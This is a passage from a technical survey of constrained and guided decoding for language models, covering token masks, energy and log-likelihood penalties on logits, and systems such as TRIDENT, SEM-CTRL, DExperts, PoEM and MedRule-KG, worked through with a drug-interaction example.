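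The checks do not help once the model has started on an approach that the rules forbid. In one TypeScript program, generated with only the grammar enforced, a model declared `divisors` as a constant and tried to change its value several lines later. The type pruner would allow the declaration, which is legal, and block the change. The model could still continue in many valid ways, but not with its original approach. In such cases, Nagy and colleagues report, models tend to produce comments and blank lines, or arithmetic nested so deeply that the engine runs out of time.

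### Rules about sequences

TRIDENT applies hard constraints to the order of events in a text. The user writes a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, the formula might require both "cat" and "politician" to appear before the text ends. TRIDENT compiles the formula into a finite automaton whose states record which of these words have appeared so far.

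TRIDENT also works out how many tokens each state still needs. In Collura and colleagues' example, "cat" takes one token, "politician" three and the end marker one, so the starting state needs five. If only four tokens are left and neither word has appeared, the text cannot satisfy the formula. TRIDENT discards every candidate that needs more tokens than remain. It also raises the scores of tokens that lead towards a missing word, and raises them more as the limit approaches. Collura and colleagues prove that the output satisfies the formula whenever some text within the limit can.

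One test of TRIDENT required sentences to contain given words in a given order. Llama 8B with TRIDENT met the requirement every time, compared with 83.3% for GPT-4 and 99.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, both without a mask. It also scored about as well as the larger models on standard measures of overlap with human-written sentences.

### Rules of a small world

In chess, the legal moves depend on where the pieces stand. *Logically Constrained Decoding* (Ma and Hu, 2025) replaces the parser of an ordinary format engine with a program that tracks the board. After each move, the program updates the position, lists the legal moves and allows only tokens that can lead to one of them.

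Nine open models played 900 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, without this constraint and another 900 with it. Without it, 897 games ended because the model attempted an illegal move, on average after about five moves. No game ended that way with the constraint, and the models lost 898 of those games and drew two.

The same method did much better on proofs. Ma and Hu asked the models to prove that three pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only two. The proof had to assume that the pigeons do fit and derive a contradiction using resolution, a rule that derives "P or R" from "P or Q" and "R or not Q". Every model succeeded in all 50 attempts with the constraint and in none of 50 without it.

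The difference lies in the tasks. A chess player can keep making legal moves without getting closer to winning. In the pigeon problem, following the rules is nearly enough to succeed, because only finitely many statements can follow from the assumptions and the contradiction is one of them. If the engine also forbids repeating a statement, an option that Ma and Hu mention, even a model that picks its steps at random will eventually reach the contradiction.

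### SEM-CTRL: rules combined with search

In most tasks, as in chess, legal continuations can still be bad ones, so a decoder needs some way to choose among them. SEM-CTRL adds a search to make this choice. Its main test is Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which a robot hand moves coloured blocks one at a time until they form a given stack.

In an example from Albinhassan and colleagues, a red, a green and a blue block are on a table, and the goal is to have red on blue and blue on green. The plan "pickup red, pickup green, stack blue green" is grammatical, but the hand cannot hold two blocks. The plan "pickup blue, stack blue red, pickup green, stack green blue" can be carried out but builds the wrong stack. A correct plan is "pickup blue, stack blue green, pickup red, stack red blue, end".

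SEM-CTRL states the rules in an Answer Set Grammar, which is a context-free grammar with logical conditions attached to its rules, together with a list of background facts. For instance, the grammar rule for "pickup" requires the hand to be empty, and the background facts give the blocks' starting positions. For each possible next token, the engine extends its partial parses of the plan and uses a logic solver to check whether at least one of them still meets all the conditions. Usually 1 to 15 tokens pass, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000.

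The search among these tokens is a Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Starting from the beginning of the plan, it follows tokens that have led to good results before or that the model considers probable but the search has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches the edge of what it has explored, it adds the tokens that the rules allow there.
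3. The model completes the plan under the rules.
4. A reward function scores the finished plan, and the search updates its record of every token along the way.

A valid plan that reaches the goal scores 1. Any other plan gets a penalty that grows with its estimated distance from the goal and, in Blocksworld, with its length.

### The comparison with o4-mini

Albinhassan and colleagues compared SEM-CTRL with several reasoning models, including o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. The tasks included 600 Blocksworld problems, small Sudokus, colouring graphs with at most five nodes, and producing strings that follow a strict pattern, such as equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order.

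| Task | SEM-CTRL, Llama 1B | SEM-CTRL, Llama 70B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a, b and c | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Two pairs of matching counts | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Repeating a string exactly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Sudoku, 3×3 and 4×4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 74.0% | 96.8% | 98.5% |

The difference between 96.8% and 98.5% on Blocksworld is not statistically significant. The published averages for graph colouring are consistent with a test of only eight problems, of which o4-mini missed two, which could explain why the gap there looks large.

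The two sides also had different information. O4-mini received a prompt and gave an answer. SEM-CTRL had the rules in formal notation and a reward function that recognised a correct answer, and it could try up to 200 complete plans per Blocksworld problem. For the strings, the reward also measured how far each attempt was from the requested length. The results show that a very small model can solve such problems when a program can check its answers, but not that it reasons better than o4-mini, which might also have improved with a checker and repeated attempts.

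With Llama 70B, SEM-CTRL generated 589 tokens per Blocksworld problem, compared with 1,545 for o4-mini. Checking the rules added 36 seconds per Blocksworld problem, and 123 seconds for the strings.

### What the rules, the reward and the search contribute

Albinhassan and colleagues also tested the system on 50 Blocksworld problems with different parts switched on and off. The table gives the share solved. "Best of many" means the model wrote many separate plans and the reward function picked the best one, without tree search.

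| Model and constraint | One greedy plan | Best of many | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, none | 0% | 6% | 12% |
| 1B, grammar only | 0% | 6% | 38% |
| 1B, full rules | 6% | 56% | 76% |
| 70B, none | 30% | 66% | 46% |
| 70B, grammar only | 30% | 66% | 62% |
| 70B, full rules | 40% | 90% | 98% |

The rules alone made every plan from the 1B model valid, but only 3 of its 50 greedy plans reached the goal. The reward alone also raised the model's score to only 3 out of 50, because the model rarely wrote a valid plan that could be selected. With both, the model solved 28 problems, and replacing separate attempts with tree search raised this to 38.

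Using the reward to choose among many unconstrained plans raised the 70B model's score from 30% to 66%, while the rules alone raised it only to 40%. Tree search without constraints did worse than separate attempts. It became the best method only when the rules had cut the possible tokens to a handful.

The model's own suggestions still matter. When Albinhassan and colleagues trained the 1B model on a fifth of the available example plans, its score with SEM-CTRL rose from 76% to 90%. With all the examples, the search needed about 13 complete plans per problem instead of 71. Without SEM-CTRL, the trained models never solved more than 16% of the problems.

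### Why the check becomes expensive

An engine that enforces JSON can compute most of its token checks before generation begins. This becomes harder as the constraint language grows more expressive, because the engine has to account for every possible continuation to determine whether a partial output can still lead to a valid result.

Some constraints that are easy to check on a finished text are impossible to check on an unfinished one. Suppose the text must be a valid proof of a given statement in first-order logic. A program can check a finished proof line by line. But before the model has written anything, the engine would have to decide whether a proof exists, and no algorithm can do that for every statement. Nagy and colleagues note that programs raise the same problem, because even if a property is decidable for each individual program, it is undecidable in general whether an unfinished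 program can be completed to satisfy it.

A length limit makes the problem solvable in principle, because the engine could try every text up to the limit. But the number of texts grows exponentially with length, so trying them all is rarely practical. Each system gives something up to make the problem manageable.

TRIDENT restricts users to a logic in which every formula has an equivalent finite automaton, so after compilation the engine only has to follow transitions. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, which rules out very complex requirements. TRIDENT also does not guarantee the most probable valid text. Finding that text is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves the problem efficiently in all cases.

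SEM-CTRL uses a more expressive logic, but its check can take exponential time in the worst case. It remains practical because its tasks have small vocabularies and fairly short answers. The strings took longest to check because their parse trees were up to 64 levels deep.

Ma and Hu's engine lists every statement that could follow from the ones already proved. The list grows with the proof, and generation slowed from 24.7 tokens per second in a proof of 126 statements to 5.5 in one of 627. In the pigeonhole proof with four pigeons and three holes, the list became unmanageable, so they forbade the model to lengthen a statement that was already a valid step, since the longer version would only be weaker. Qwen2.5 7B then completed the proof, but the rule also blocked logically sound steps.

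ChopChop gives up soundness when it checks types, and the check also slows generation. It added between roughly 50 and 560 milliseconds per token. CodeLlama-13B takes 81 milliseconds to produce a token on the same hardware, and the TypeScript check more than doubled its running time. In the TypeScript tests, the first token that ChopChop tried was acceptable 96.4% of the time, so it can test tokens one by one instead of computing a full mask.

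Li and colleagues designed sLua, a simplified version of the scripting language Lua in which a program states a variable's type before giving its value. The engine then knows which type to expect when an expression begins, so it has far fewer possibilities to track. It can still generate every correct sLua program. With further restrictions, Li and colleagues could guarantee that scripts for a video game would finish without errors.

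A drawback of a special language is that models have seen little or none of it in training. In ChopChop's rewriting test, DeepSeek-Coder received a description of the small invented language but often wrote Python, Lisp or TypeScript instead when it ran without the equivalence check.

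## Adding an energy or log-likelihood term to the logits

Masking "true" makes the solver's result final, even when a fact in the solver's program is missing or wrong. The decoder can instead lower the logit of "true" by a finite amount, so that "true" remains the most likely token if the model originally gave it a high enough probability.

### What a penalty does to the odds

Let E(v) be the energy of token v at the current step. In the simplest case, the energy is 1 if the token breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. It can be hard to compute while the text is unfinished, but every method combines it with the logits in the same way.

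The decoder subtracts λE(v) from the token's logit. Because exp(z(v) − λE(v)) = exp(z(v)) × exp(−λE(v)), the softmax then gives

p′(v) = p(v) exp(−λE(v)) / Z,

where Z = Σ p(u) exp(−λE(u)) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for every token, so it cancels in the odds of token a against token b:

p′(a) / p′(b) = p(a) / p(b) × exp(−λ(E(a) − E(b))).

If token a breaks the rule and token b doesn't, the penalty multiplies the odds of a relative to b by exp(−λ). If both tokens break the rule, or neither does, their relative odds stay the same.

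In the drug example, the format mask leaves "true" at 0.667 and "false" at 0.333. With λ = 2, the factor is e⁻² ≈ 0.135, which reduces the weight of "true" to 0.667 × 0.135 = 0.090. Dividing both weights by their sum, 0.424, gives probabilities of 0.213 for "true" and 0.787 for "false", so the odds change from 2 to 1 in favour of "true" to 3.7 to 1 in favour of "false".

The format mask is still useful here. Without it, the same penalty gives 0.17 for "true", 0.62 for "false" and 0.21 for "probably". The probability that "true" loses goes to the unpenalised tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, so the invalid answer "probably" becomes twice as likely.

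A mask is the limit of this penalty as λ grows. If α is again the feasible mass, then Z = α + (1 − α)e^(−λ). As λ increases, the second term approaches zero and the probability of each token that obeys the rule approaches p(v)/α, which is what a mask produces. The two differ only when every token breaks the rule. A mask then leaves no tokens to choose from, while a penalty lowers all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

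The logit for "true" is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than the logit for "false", so under greedy decoding any λ above 0.69 changes the answer to "false" and any smaller λ leaves it as "true". Sampling at a low temperature falls between greedy decoding and sampling at T = 1. Dividing the logits by T also divides the penalty by T, so the odds of "true" against "false" become (2e^(−λ))^(1/T). With λ = 2, the probability of "true" is 21.3% at T = 1 but only 6.8% at T = 0.5. A developer who tunes λ at one temperature therefore has to check it again at another.

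### Why the penalty is exponential

There are other ways to make "true" less likely, such as subtracting a fixed amount from its probability. The argument for the exponential form is that it achieves a given reduction in rule-breaking with the smallest change to the base distribution, if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that change:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v)).

This is zero if the new distribution q equals the base distribution p, and positive otherwise.

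Suppose a developer wants the average energy to be c. With energies of 0 and 1, c is simply the probability of breaking the rule. Many distributions meet this requirement. One of them, q*, has the form p(v) exp(−λE(v))/Z, with λ set so that the average energy comes out at c. For any other candidate q, the divergence splits into two sums:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v) / q*(v)) + Σ q(v) log(q*(v) / p(v)).

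The first sum is KL(q‖q*). In the second, the logarithm equals −λE(v) − log Z, and its average is −λc − log Z for every distribution with average energy c. That includes q* itself, so the second sum equals KL(q*‖p). Hence

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q*) + KL(q*‖p).

Every candidate other than q* is further from the base distribution, by exactly its divergence from q*.

In the drug example without the format mask, the penalty of 2 lowered "true" to 0.17 and kept "false" and "probably" at their original ratio of three to one, for a divergence of 0.39. Giving all the remaining probability to "false" would break the rule just as rarely but raise the divergence to 0.63. The hospital would prefer this second distribution because "probably" is invalid. The penalty enforces the stated requirement with the least KL divergence from the model's original distribution, but it doesn't enforce requirements that the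 developer left out.

If there is no fixed target and the decoder instead minimises KL(q‖p) plus λ times the average energy, the solution is again p(v) exp(−λE(v))/Z. Here λ sets how much divergence the decoder accepts to reduce violations. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) derives this solution for a general token score, although its λ multiplies the divergence and is therefore the reciprocal of the one used here. The paper also shows that using the model's own logit as the score only changes the temperature. To change how the tokens are ranked, the energy has to add information that the logits lack.

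The exponential form depends on the choice of KL divergence. Dai and Du show that other divergences lead to power laws, some of which give certain outcomes a probability of exactly zero. Ji and colleagues give a related example called sparsemax, which penalises the sum of squared probabilities and removes low-scoring tokens without a mask. KL divergence is convenient in practice because its solution simply adds a term to the logits.

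### The penalty as evidence

Nothing so far determines how large λ should be. Bayes' rule offers an answer if the developer knows how reliable the rule is. For evidence e,

p(v | e) ∝ p(v) × p(e | v).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the decoder should add log p(e | v), the log-likelihood of the evidence, to the logit of v. Only differences in this term between tokens affect their probabilities.

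Suppose the solver classifies the two drugs as unsafe together, and that it classifies 95% of safe pairs and 95% of unsafe pairs correctly. The probability of this result is 0.95 if "false" is the right answer and 0.05 if "true" is. The ratio is 19, so the penalty on "true" should be ln 19 ≈ 2.94. The odds of "true" fall from 2 to 2/19, so its probability is about 9.5%.

In general, a solver that is right with probability r justifies a penalty of ln(r/(1 − r)):

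| Penalty λ | Reliability it implies | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 42.4% |
| 2 | 88% | 21.3% |
| 2.94 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 4.60 | 99% | 2.0% |
| 6.91 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Infinite (a mask) | 100% | 0% |

On this reading, a developer who uses a mask is assuming that the rule and its facts are never wrong.

The 95% must describe how often the solver classifies pairs correctly, not how often its warnings are right. If only 1% of all pairs are unsafe, only 16% of the pairs flagged by a solver with this accuracy are unsafe. Bayes' rule accounts for such background rates through the base probabilities. The example uses the model's initial preference for "true" as these probabilities, which makes sense only if that preference reflects how likely the pair is to be safe. A model may also prefer "true" just because the word follows a colon more often in its training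 data.

The solver's two error rates can also differ. Suppose the hospital's list of facts is incomplete, so the solver flags only 60% of unsafe pairs, but it wrongly flags just 1% of safe ones. A warning then justifies a penalty of ln 60 ≈ 4.09 on "true". The solver gives no warning for 99% of safe pairs and 40% of unsafe ones, so the absence of a warning justifies raising "true" by ln(0.99/0.40) ≈ 0.91, which takes its probability from 67% to 83%. If a missing fact keeps the solver from flagging an unsafe pair, "false" therefore still has a probability of 17%, whereas a mask that treated every unflagged pair as safe would have removed it.

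### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule requires that the base probabilities do not already include the evidence. In the drug example they should already include it, because the prompt contains both the facts and the rule. A conclusion that follows from the prompt adds no information, so a model that reasoned perfectly would need no shift. The penalty helps because this model's probabilities do not reflect the conclusion.

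A model may start from the same two-to-one preference but use the facts in its prompt correctly, so that it already gives "true" a probability of only 9.5%. Adding the penalty of 2.94 on top of this reduces the probability to 0.55%. This does no harm if the facts are right, but the evidence justified a 9.5% chance that they are wrong in this case, and the decoder now uses 0.55% instead. A developer can estimate how much of the evidence a model already uses by comparing its probabilities with and without the facts in the prompt.

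Overlapping rules cause the same problem. Suppose a second rule classes every inhibitor of the enzyme as unsafe with drug B. It relies on the same fact about drug A as the first rule, so if that fact is wrong, both rules fail. Applying a penalty of 2.94 for each rule again lowers the probability of "true" to 0.55%, which would be correct only if the two rules erred independently. If they always agree, the second should add nothing, and if they overlap partly, it should add only the log-likelihood of its result given the first rule's result.

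Dai and Du state this requirement for energies in general. Adding one term per condition gives the right distribution if the conditions are independent given the text. They also point out that the base distribution must be counted only once. If a developer combines three models, each trained to write text with one desired property, adding their energies counts ordinary fluency three times. The correct sum is the base model's energy plus the difference between each specialised model's energy and the base model's.

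Each redundant rule with a finite penalty increases the total penalty, so a developer has to look for overlap before setting the weights. Redundant masks don't change the output, because removing a token twice has the same effect as removing it once.

### AND, OR and NOT

Requirements are often joined by "and" or "or". The hospital may want an answer that obeys both an interaction rule and a dosage rule, or one that either refuses the combination or includes a warning. Dai and Du translate these operations into arithmetic. Let E_A be 0 for a text that satisfies requirement A and C for one that doesn't, and define E_B the same way for requirement B.

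- **A and B:** E_A + E_B
- **A or B:** −log(exp(−E_A) + exp(−E_B)), a smooth version of the smaller of the two energies
- **B but not A:** E_B − E_A + C

With C = 2, the combined energies are:

| The text satisfies | A and B | A or B | B but not A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | −0.69 | 2 |
| Only A | 2 | −0.13 | 4 |
| Only B | 2 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Neither | 4 | 1.31 | 2 |

In the "and" and "but not" columns, exactly the texts that the logic allows have the lowest energy. The other values differ from true-or-false logic. Under "and", a text that fails both requirements has a higher energy than one that fails only one, although both are false in logic. Under "or", a text that satisfies both requirements gets a bonus of 0.57 over one that satisfies only one, and a text that satisfies neither gets a penalty of 1.43 instead of 2. Using the minimum of E_A and E_B would remove both of these "or"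 effects.

Negation needs care when an energy counts violations without a cap at C. Subtracting such an energy rewards every additional violation, so a model could keep lowering the total by breaking the rule repeatedly. Dai and Du warn that the resulting distribution may not exist, because the sum over all possibilities can be infinite.

For symbolic rules, a simpler option is to have a program evaluate the whole logical formula and apply a single penalty if it is false. This avoids the "or" bonus and the double counting of overlapping rules. Combining energies is more useful when the scores are graded or come from different programs, or when violating two requirements is worse than violating one.

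### Shifts learned from data

Nobody has written complete rules for qualities such as toxicity or a formal tone, so researchers trained models to supply the shift in the logits, using the same mathematics.

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a small language model whose output depends on a label such as "positive" or "negative". It runs this model once with each label and applies Bayes' rule to the two results to get, for every possible next token, the probability that the text belongs to the desired class. An ordinary classifier would have to run once for each candidate token. GeDi raises this probability to a power greater than 1, deliberately giving the evidence extra weight, and multiplies it into the base distribution. It then removes many of the lowest-scoring tokens, so it both shifts the logits and masks some of them.

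In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained classifiers to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have a desired property. This prediction is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. They noted that multiplying the log-likelihood term by a constant would strengthen control but depart from Bayes' rule, so they did not scale it.

In one test, Yang and Klein had GPT-2, an early language model, complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The new line had to have the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. They treated these properties as independent and added the log-probabilities from three predictors, one for each property. This succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 0% for the unmodified model and 21% for one they had fine-tuned for the task. As they point out, a system with hard constraints could succeed every time, because a program can check metre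 and rhyme word by word, which it could not do for topic or formality.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, obtained the shift by subtracting the logits of one small model from those of another:

z′(v) = z(v) + α(z⁺(v) − z⁻(v)).

The logits z⁺ come from an "expert" trained on desirable text and z⁻ from an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text, while α sets the strength of the shift (it is unrelated to the feasible mass). The decoder multiplies p(v) by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α. A token that has the same probability under both models keeps its weight. Liu and colleagues first removed the base model's least probable tokens so that a large shift could not make implausible words likely.

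The experiment used 25 sampled continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. For 52.0% of the prompts, unsteered GPT-2 produced at least one continuation that an automatic classifier labeled toxic. Steering reduced this to 12.8%. The steered text was somewhat less predictable to a larger model, which is a rough sign of lower fluency.

SWAI, the reading-level method of An and colleagues, needs no trained models to supply the logit shift. It bases each token's score on the logarithm of the token's odds of appearing in texts at the desired level divided by its odds in other texts. This closely resembles the log-likelihood term in Bayes' rule, but SWAI uses it only to rank tokens, after adjusting for how rare they are. SWAI then adds a constant 1.5 to the logits of the favoured tokens, which multiplies their odds relative to the other tokens by about 4.5.

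An and colleagues checked that the counts caused the effect. When they shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy on reading levels fell by 28 to 46 percentage points. When they aimed for elementary texts but used the scores for advanced ones, accuracy on the elementary level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. Three human readers recognised the intended level in 63% to 78% of cases, depending on the level, which was less often than the judging model did.

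### A shift and a mask in the same system

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, compared the two interventions directly. They wanted a model to behave as if it had never seen part of its training data. Retraining a large model without that material takes a lot of compute, so they trained two small models, one with the material and one without it, and used the difference between their logits to steer the large one. Their first method adds α times this difference to the large model's logits, as in DExperts. Their second blocks the k tokens on which the small models disagree most. In the tests, they set these tokens' logits to the original model's kth-highest logit instead of minus infinity, because a probability of zero would have made one of the measures meaningless.

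The table shows their results on TOFU, a standard test of such forgetting, with an 8B model and two 1B helpers. Higher scores are better, and the privacy score falls if a model suppresses the material too little or too much.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained without the material | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
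| Shift, α = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Blocking, k = 20 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Blocking has the best overall score, but the shift comes closer to the retrained model on every measure. The better choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to prevent toxic output may prefer blocking, which suppresses more strongly. By contrast, Merchant and Levy describe a bank that wants to know what a model would have predicted about the economy before the 2008 crisis. If a fair estimate at the time was a 20% chance of recession, a model that suppresses the topic too strongly will give a figure that is too low.

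Shifting the logits too far causes the same problem. As α rose from 1.5 to 4, the forgetting score increased from 0.56 to 0.83, but privacy fell from 0.95 to 0.63 and usefulness from 1.00 to 0.82. If the two small models differed from each other exactly as the two large ones do, the best α would be 1. The best α was 1.5 with 1B small models and 1.2 with 3B ones, which suggests that the difference between smaller models is weaker and needs a larger multiplier.

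Learned shifts can also pick up differences unrelated to the goal. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, used the same method to keep financial models from relying on hindsight and found it sensitive to the layout of answers. If the large model is about to write a company's name after "1." but a small model is likely to write a ticker symbol there, the difference between the small models' logits may be mostly noise. These formatting differences would not affect a symbolic rule about companies, although its program would still have to recognise both names and ticker symbols.

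### Choosing weights by regression

When several learned shifts act together, somebody still has to choose their weights. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, estimate them from data. They start from several versions of one model. Each has already gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce texts that earn a high reward, and each learned from a different reward. Such training usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. For a reward r and a penalty weight β, the ideal result is

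p_r(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This is again the formula for an energy penalty, with the reward as a negative energy and 1/β as λ. The log-ratio between a trained model and the original therefore equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant. Hamidieh and colleagues score a small set of sample texts with a new reward and use linear regression to find the combination of log-ratios that best predicts those scores. The decoder then adds the weighted log-ratios to the original model's logits at each step. This only approximates the ideal distribution over whole texts.

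In the mathematics test, one model had learned to give correct answers and another to keep to a desired length. For rewards that combined the two goals, the weights came directly from the reward formula. The steered model's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of that of a model trained on the combined reward, and its average length was within 15 tokens. The best single model differed from the trained model by up to 10 percentage points in accuracy and up to 88 tokens in length.

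A developer who had sample texts with reliable scores could use regression to set the weights of symbolic rules in a similar way. Regression fits all the weights together, so it would also split the weight between overlapping rules instead of counting their shared evidence twice.

### Masks and shifts compared

The table assumes a rule that gives each offending token an energy of 1 and every other token an energy of 0.

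| | Mask | Logit shift of −λ |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | Only texts that avoid the offending tokens | All texts that were possible before |
| Odds of an offending token against a permitted one | Fall to zero | Shrink by the factor e^(−λ) |
| Odds between two permitted tokens | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Effect of applying the same rule twice | None beyond the first time | Odds shrink by e^(−2λ) in total |
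| Effect if every token breaks the rule | No token remains | None |
| Greedy choice changes when | The top token breaks the rule | The top token breaks the rule and leads the best permitted token by less than λ |
| Implied reliability of the rule | 100% | e^λ/(1 + e^λ), or 88% for λ = 2 |
| "True" in the drug example | 0% | 21.3% for λ = 2 |

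## Symbolic energies: scoring unfinished text against rules

The penalty on "true" was easy to compute because the answer was a single word in a fixed field. If the hospital's software lets the model answer in prose, the decoder has to extract the claim about the two drugs after every token, often before the sentence is complete.

### From half a sentence to a penalty

Suppose the model has written "Taking drug A with drug B is". Its candidates for the next token are "safe" (0.5), "not" (0.2), "generally" (0.2) and "un" (0.1), the beginning of "unsafe". The rule forbids any text that calls the pair safe. For each candidate, a rule-based scorer has to:

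1. Append the token to the text.
2. Extract the entities and claims. This includes matching each drug to an entry in the list of facts, whatever brand name or abbreviation the model used.
3. Evaluate the rules on those claims.
4. Return the energy for this particular token.

Only "safe" completes a forbidden claim. With λ = 2, its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.12, while "not" and "generally" rise to 0.35 each and "un" rises to 0.18. If the decoder picks "generally", "safe" could still come next, and the scorer would have to penalize it then.

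Extracting claims from unfinished text is the hard part. A scorer that only looks for the word "safe" would also penalise "not safe" and so discourage the correct answer. "Safe only under close monitoring" starts like the forbidden claim but may be acceptable. A JSON engine avoids these problems because JSON, unlike ordinary prose, has a grammar that defines exactly what each character does.

Most unfinished sentences don't yet make a claim that can be checked against a rule. A scorer that treats an undecided rule as satisfied reacts only when a token completes the violation, and by then the sentence may have few good endings left. The alternative is to estimate whether the finished text will satisfy the rule.

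In *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023) used a language model for this estimate. They put the constraint into words, such as "This will be a sentence with these concepts: run team field drill", and computed how probable that sentence was after the unfinished text. The decoder added λ times that sentence's average log-probability per token to the text's own score. In one example, "summer" was the more likely next word, but the sentence had to include "snow", so the method ranked "winter" higher. With Falcon-40B-Instruct, the method raised the share of required words that appeared from 88.7% under greedy decoding to 97.6%.

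Tu and colleagues also tested directly whether the estimates ranked a text that met the constraint higher than one that did not. Accuracy was high for complete sentences but dropped sharply for unfinished ones that differed only in their last word, which is the comparison a decoder has to make at every step. Many models still exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The cost of scoring every candidate

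Carnot-EBM's *guided-decoding-adapter* is an add-on that checks text against rules while an open model writes. On an ordinary processor, it typically takes 0.276 milliseconds to extract the claims from a text and 0.006 milliseconds to check them. Doing this separately for each of 128,000 candidates for the next token would take about 36 seconds per step. Checking only the 50 most probable candidates would take 14 milliseconds, which is tolerable if the model itself needs 20 milliseconds per step.

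Decoders therefore usually score only the top candidates. In their keyword test, Tu and colleagues scored twice as many candidates as their beam search kept, plus the tokens of the required words, which might otherwise have been left out. When reducing toxicity, they scored the top 50 candidates. Decoding was still slow because their scorer was a language model. A short sentence took 4.8 seconds, compared with 1.0 for greedy decoding, and a long answer took 63.2 seconds, compared with 10.2.

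The decoder must also handle the tokens it does not score. If it scores only the top 50 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the 51st token avoids the penalty applied to the first 50 and gains probability even if it breaks the same rule. If it masks the unscored tokens, it may remove the only token that leads to a correct answer.

Running the check only every few tokens, an option in the Carnot adapter, also saves time. The program may then find a violation several tokens after the model wrote it, and an ordinary decoder cannot go back and delete it.

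### A penalty that cancels

A rule penalty computed once from the text so far and subtracted from every logit has no effect, however many rules the text breaks, because subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

The Carnot adapter's model card, its documentation page, describes this procedure. The program counts the violations in the text so far, multiplies the count by a constant α (0.5 by default), and subtracts the product from all logits. With two violations, the logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0 from the drug example become 0.79, 0.10 and −1. Their exponentials are about 2.2, 1.1 and 0.37, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, so the probabilities don't change. The order of the tokens stays the same, as the card states, but its claim that the penalty increases entropy is wrong. To flatten the distribution, the program would have to divide the logits, as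 a higher temperature does.

Carnot-EBM labels the adapter a "Research Artifact" that is "Not Production-Ready" and warns that nobody has validated the guidance on live models. The gain from 55.5% to 62.5% on GSM8K listed in the card came from a simulated model with programmed errors. If the code does what the card describes, the penalty could not produce such a gain when a real model samples from a softmax.

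Even with a correct scorer, once the text has called the pair safe, most continuations keep that violation, so their shared penalty cancels. A token that adds a violation loses probability, and one that repairs the earlier claim gains some. The scorer must therefore evaluate the text with each candidate appended. If it scores only the existing text, the probabilities before and after the penalty will be identical at every step, so comparing them quickly reveals the mistake.

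### How MedRule-KG works

*MedRule-KG* (Su, 2026) describes a system for questions much like the hospital's. It has a small knowledge graph, which stores facts such as "drug A inhibits enzyme E", and three families of rules. The first covers drugs that inhibit the enzyme responsible for clearing another drug. The second covers conflicts involving several enzymes, and the third covers drugs that share a toxic effect, such as a particular disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

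The system uses the graph at three points. It places about five relevant facts in the prompt, adjusts token probabilities while the model writes, and checks the finished answer. The adjustment starts from an energy for whole texts:

E(y) = −log p(y) + Σ λi (1 − gi(y)).

Here gi(y) is 1 if the text satisfies rule i and 0 if it breaks it, with values in between for partial satisfaction. During decoding, the corresponding formula for a token is

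p′(yt) ∝ p(yt) exp(−Σ λi (1 − gi(y1 … yt))).

The rules evaluate text that includes the candidate yt, so the penalty can differ between candidates. But Su's definition of the first rule could still make the penalty cancel out. It sets g to 0 whenever the graph contains the facts that drug A inhibits the enzyme and that the enzyme clears drug B. Read literally, this penalises "safe" and "unsafe" equally, because it doesn't depend on what the text claims. An earlier paper with the same short title, *MedRule-KG* (Su, 2025), avoids this by comparing the model's answer with the one that follows from the facts.

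Each fact has a confidence ω between 0 and 1, and Su multiplies the rule's weight by it, so doubtful facts lead to smaller penalties. This is reasonable as a rough adjustment but does not follow from Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, a solver that was right half the time would justify no penalty, and one that was never wrong would justify an infinite penalty. Using those reliabilities as ω would give λ/2 and λ instead. The enzyme rule also depends on two facts, but the formula includes only one confidence. If the facts have independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is 0.72.

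Su adds a further term to the logits, based on how plausible a fact is:

φ = −‖h + w − t‖².

The letters h, w and t stand for lists of numbers that represent the first entity, the relation and the second entity. A fact counts as plausible if h + w is close to t. This score is computed from those numbers, whereas the rules use explicit logic. It could help the model name the right enzyme after "drug A inhibits", but it has no obvious way to favour "false" over "true", since neither word is an entity in the graph.

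Finally, a program called the verifier matches the names in the answer to the graph and evaluates every rule. If the answer breaks one, the verifier makes the smallest edit that fixes it, such as changing the recommendation or inserting a warning.

### Degrees of truth

To combine partly satisfied rules, Su uses the product for "and" and the maximum for "or":

g(A and B) = g(A) × g(B), g(A or B) = max(g(A), g(B)).

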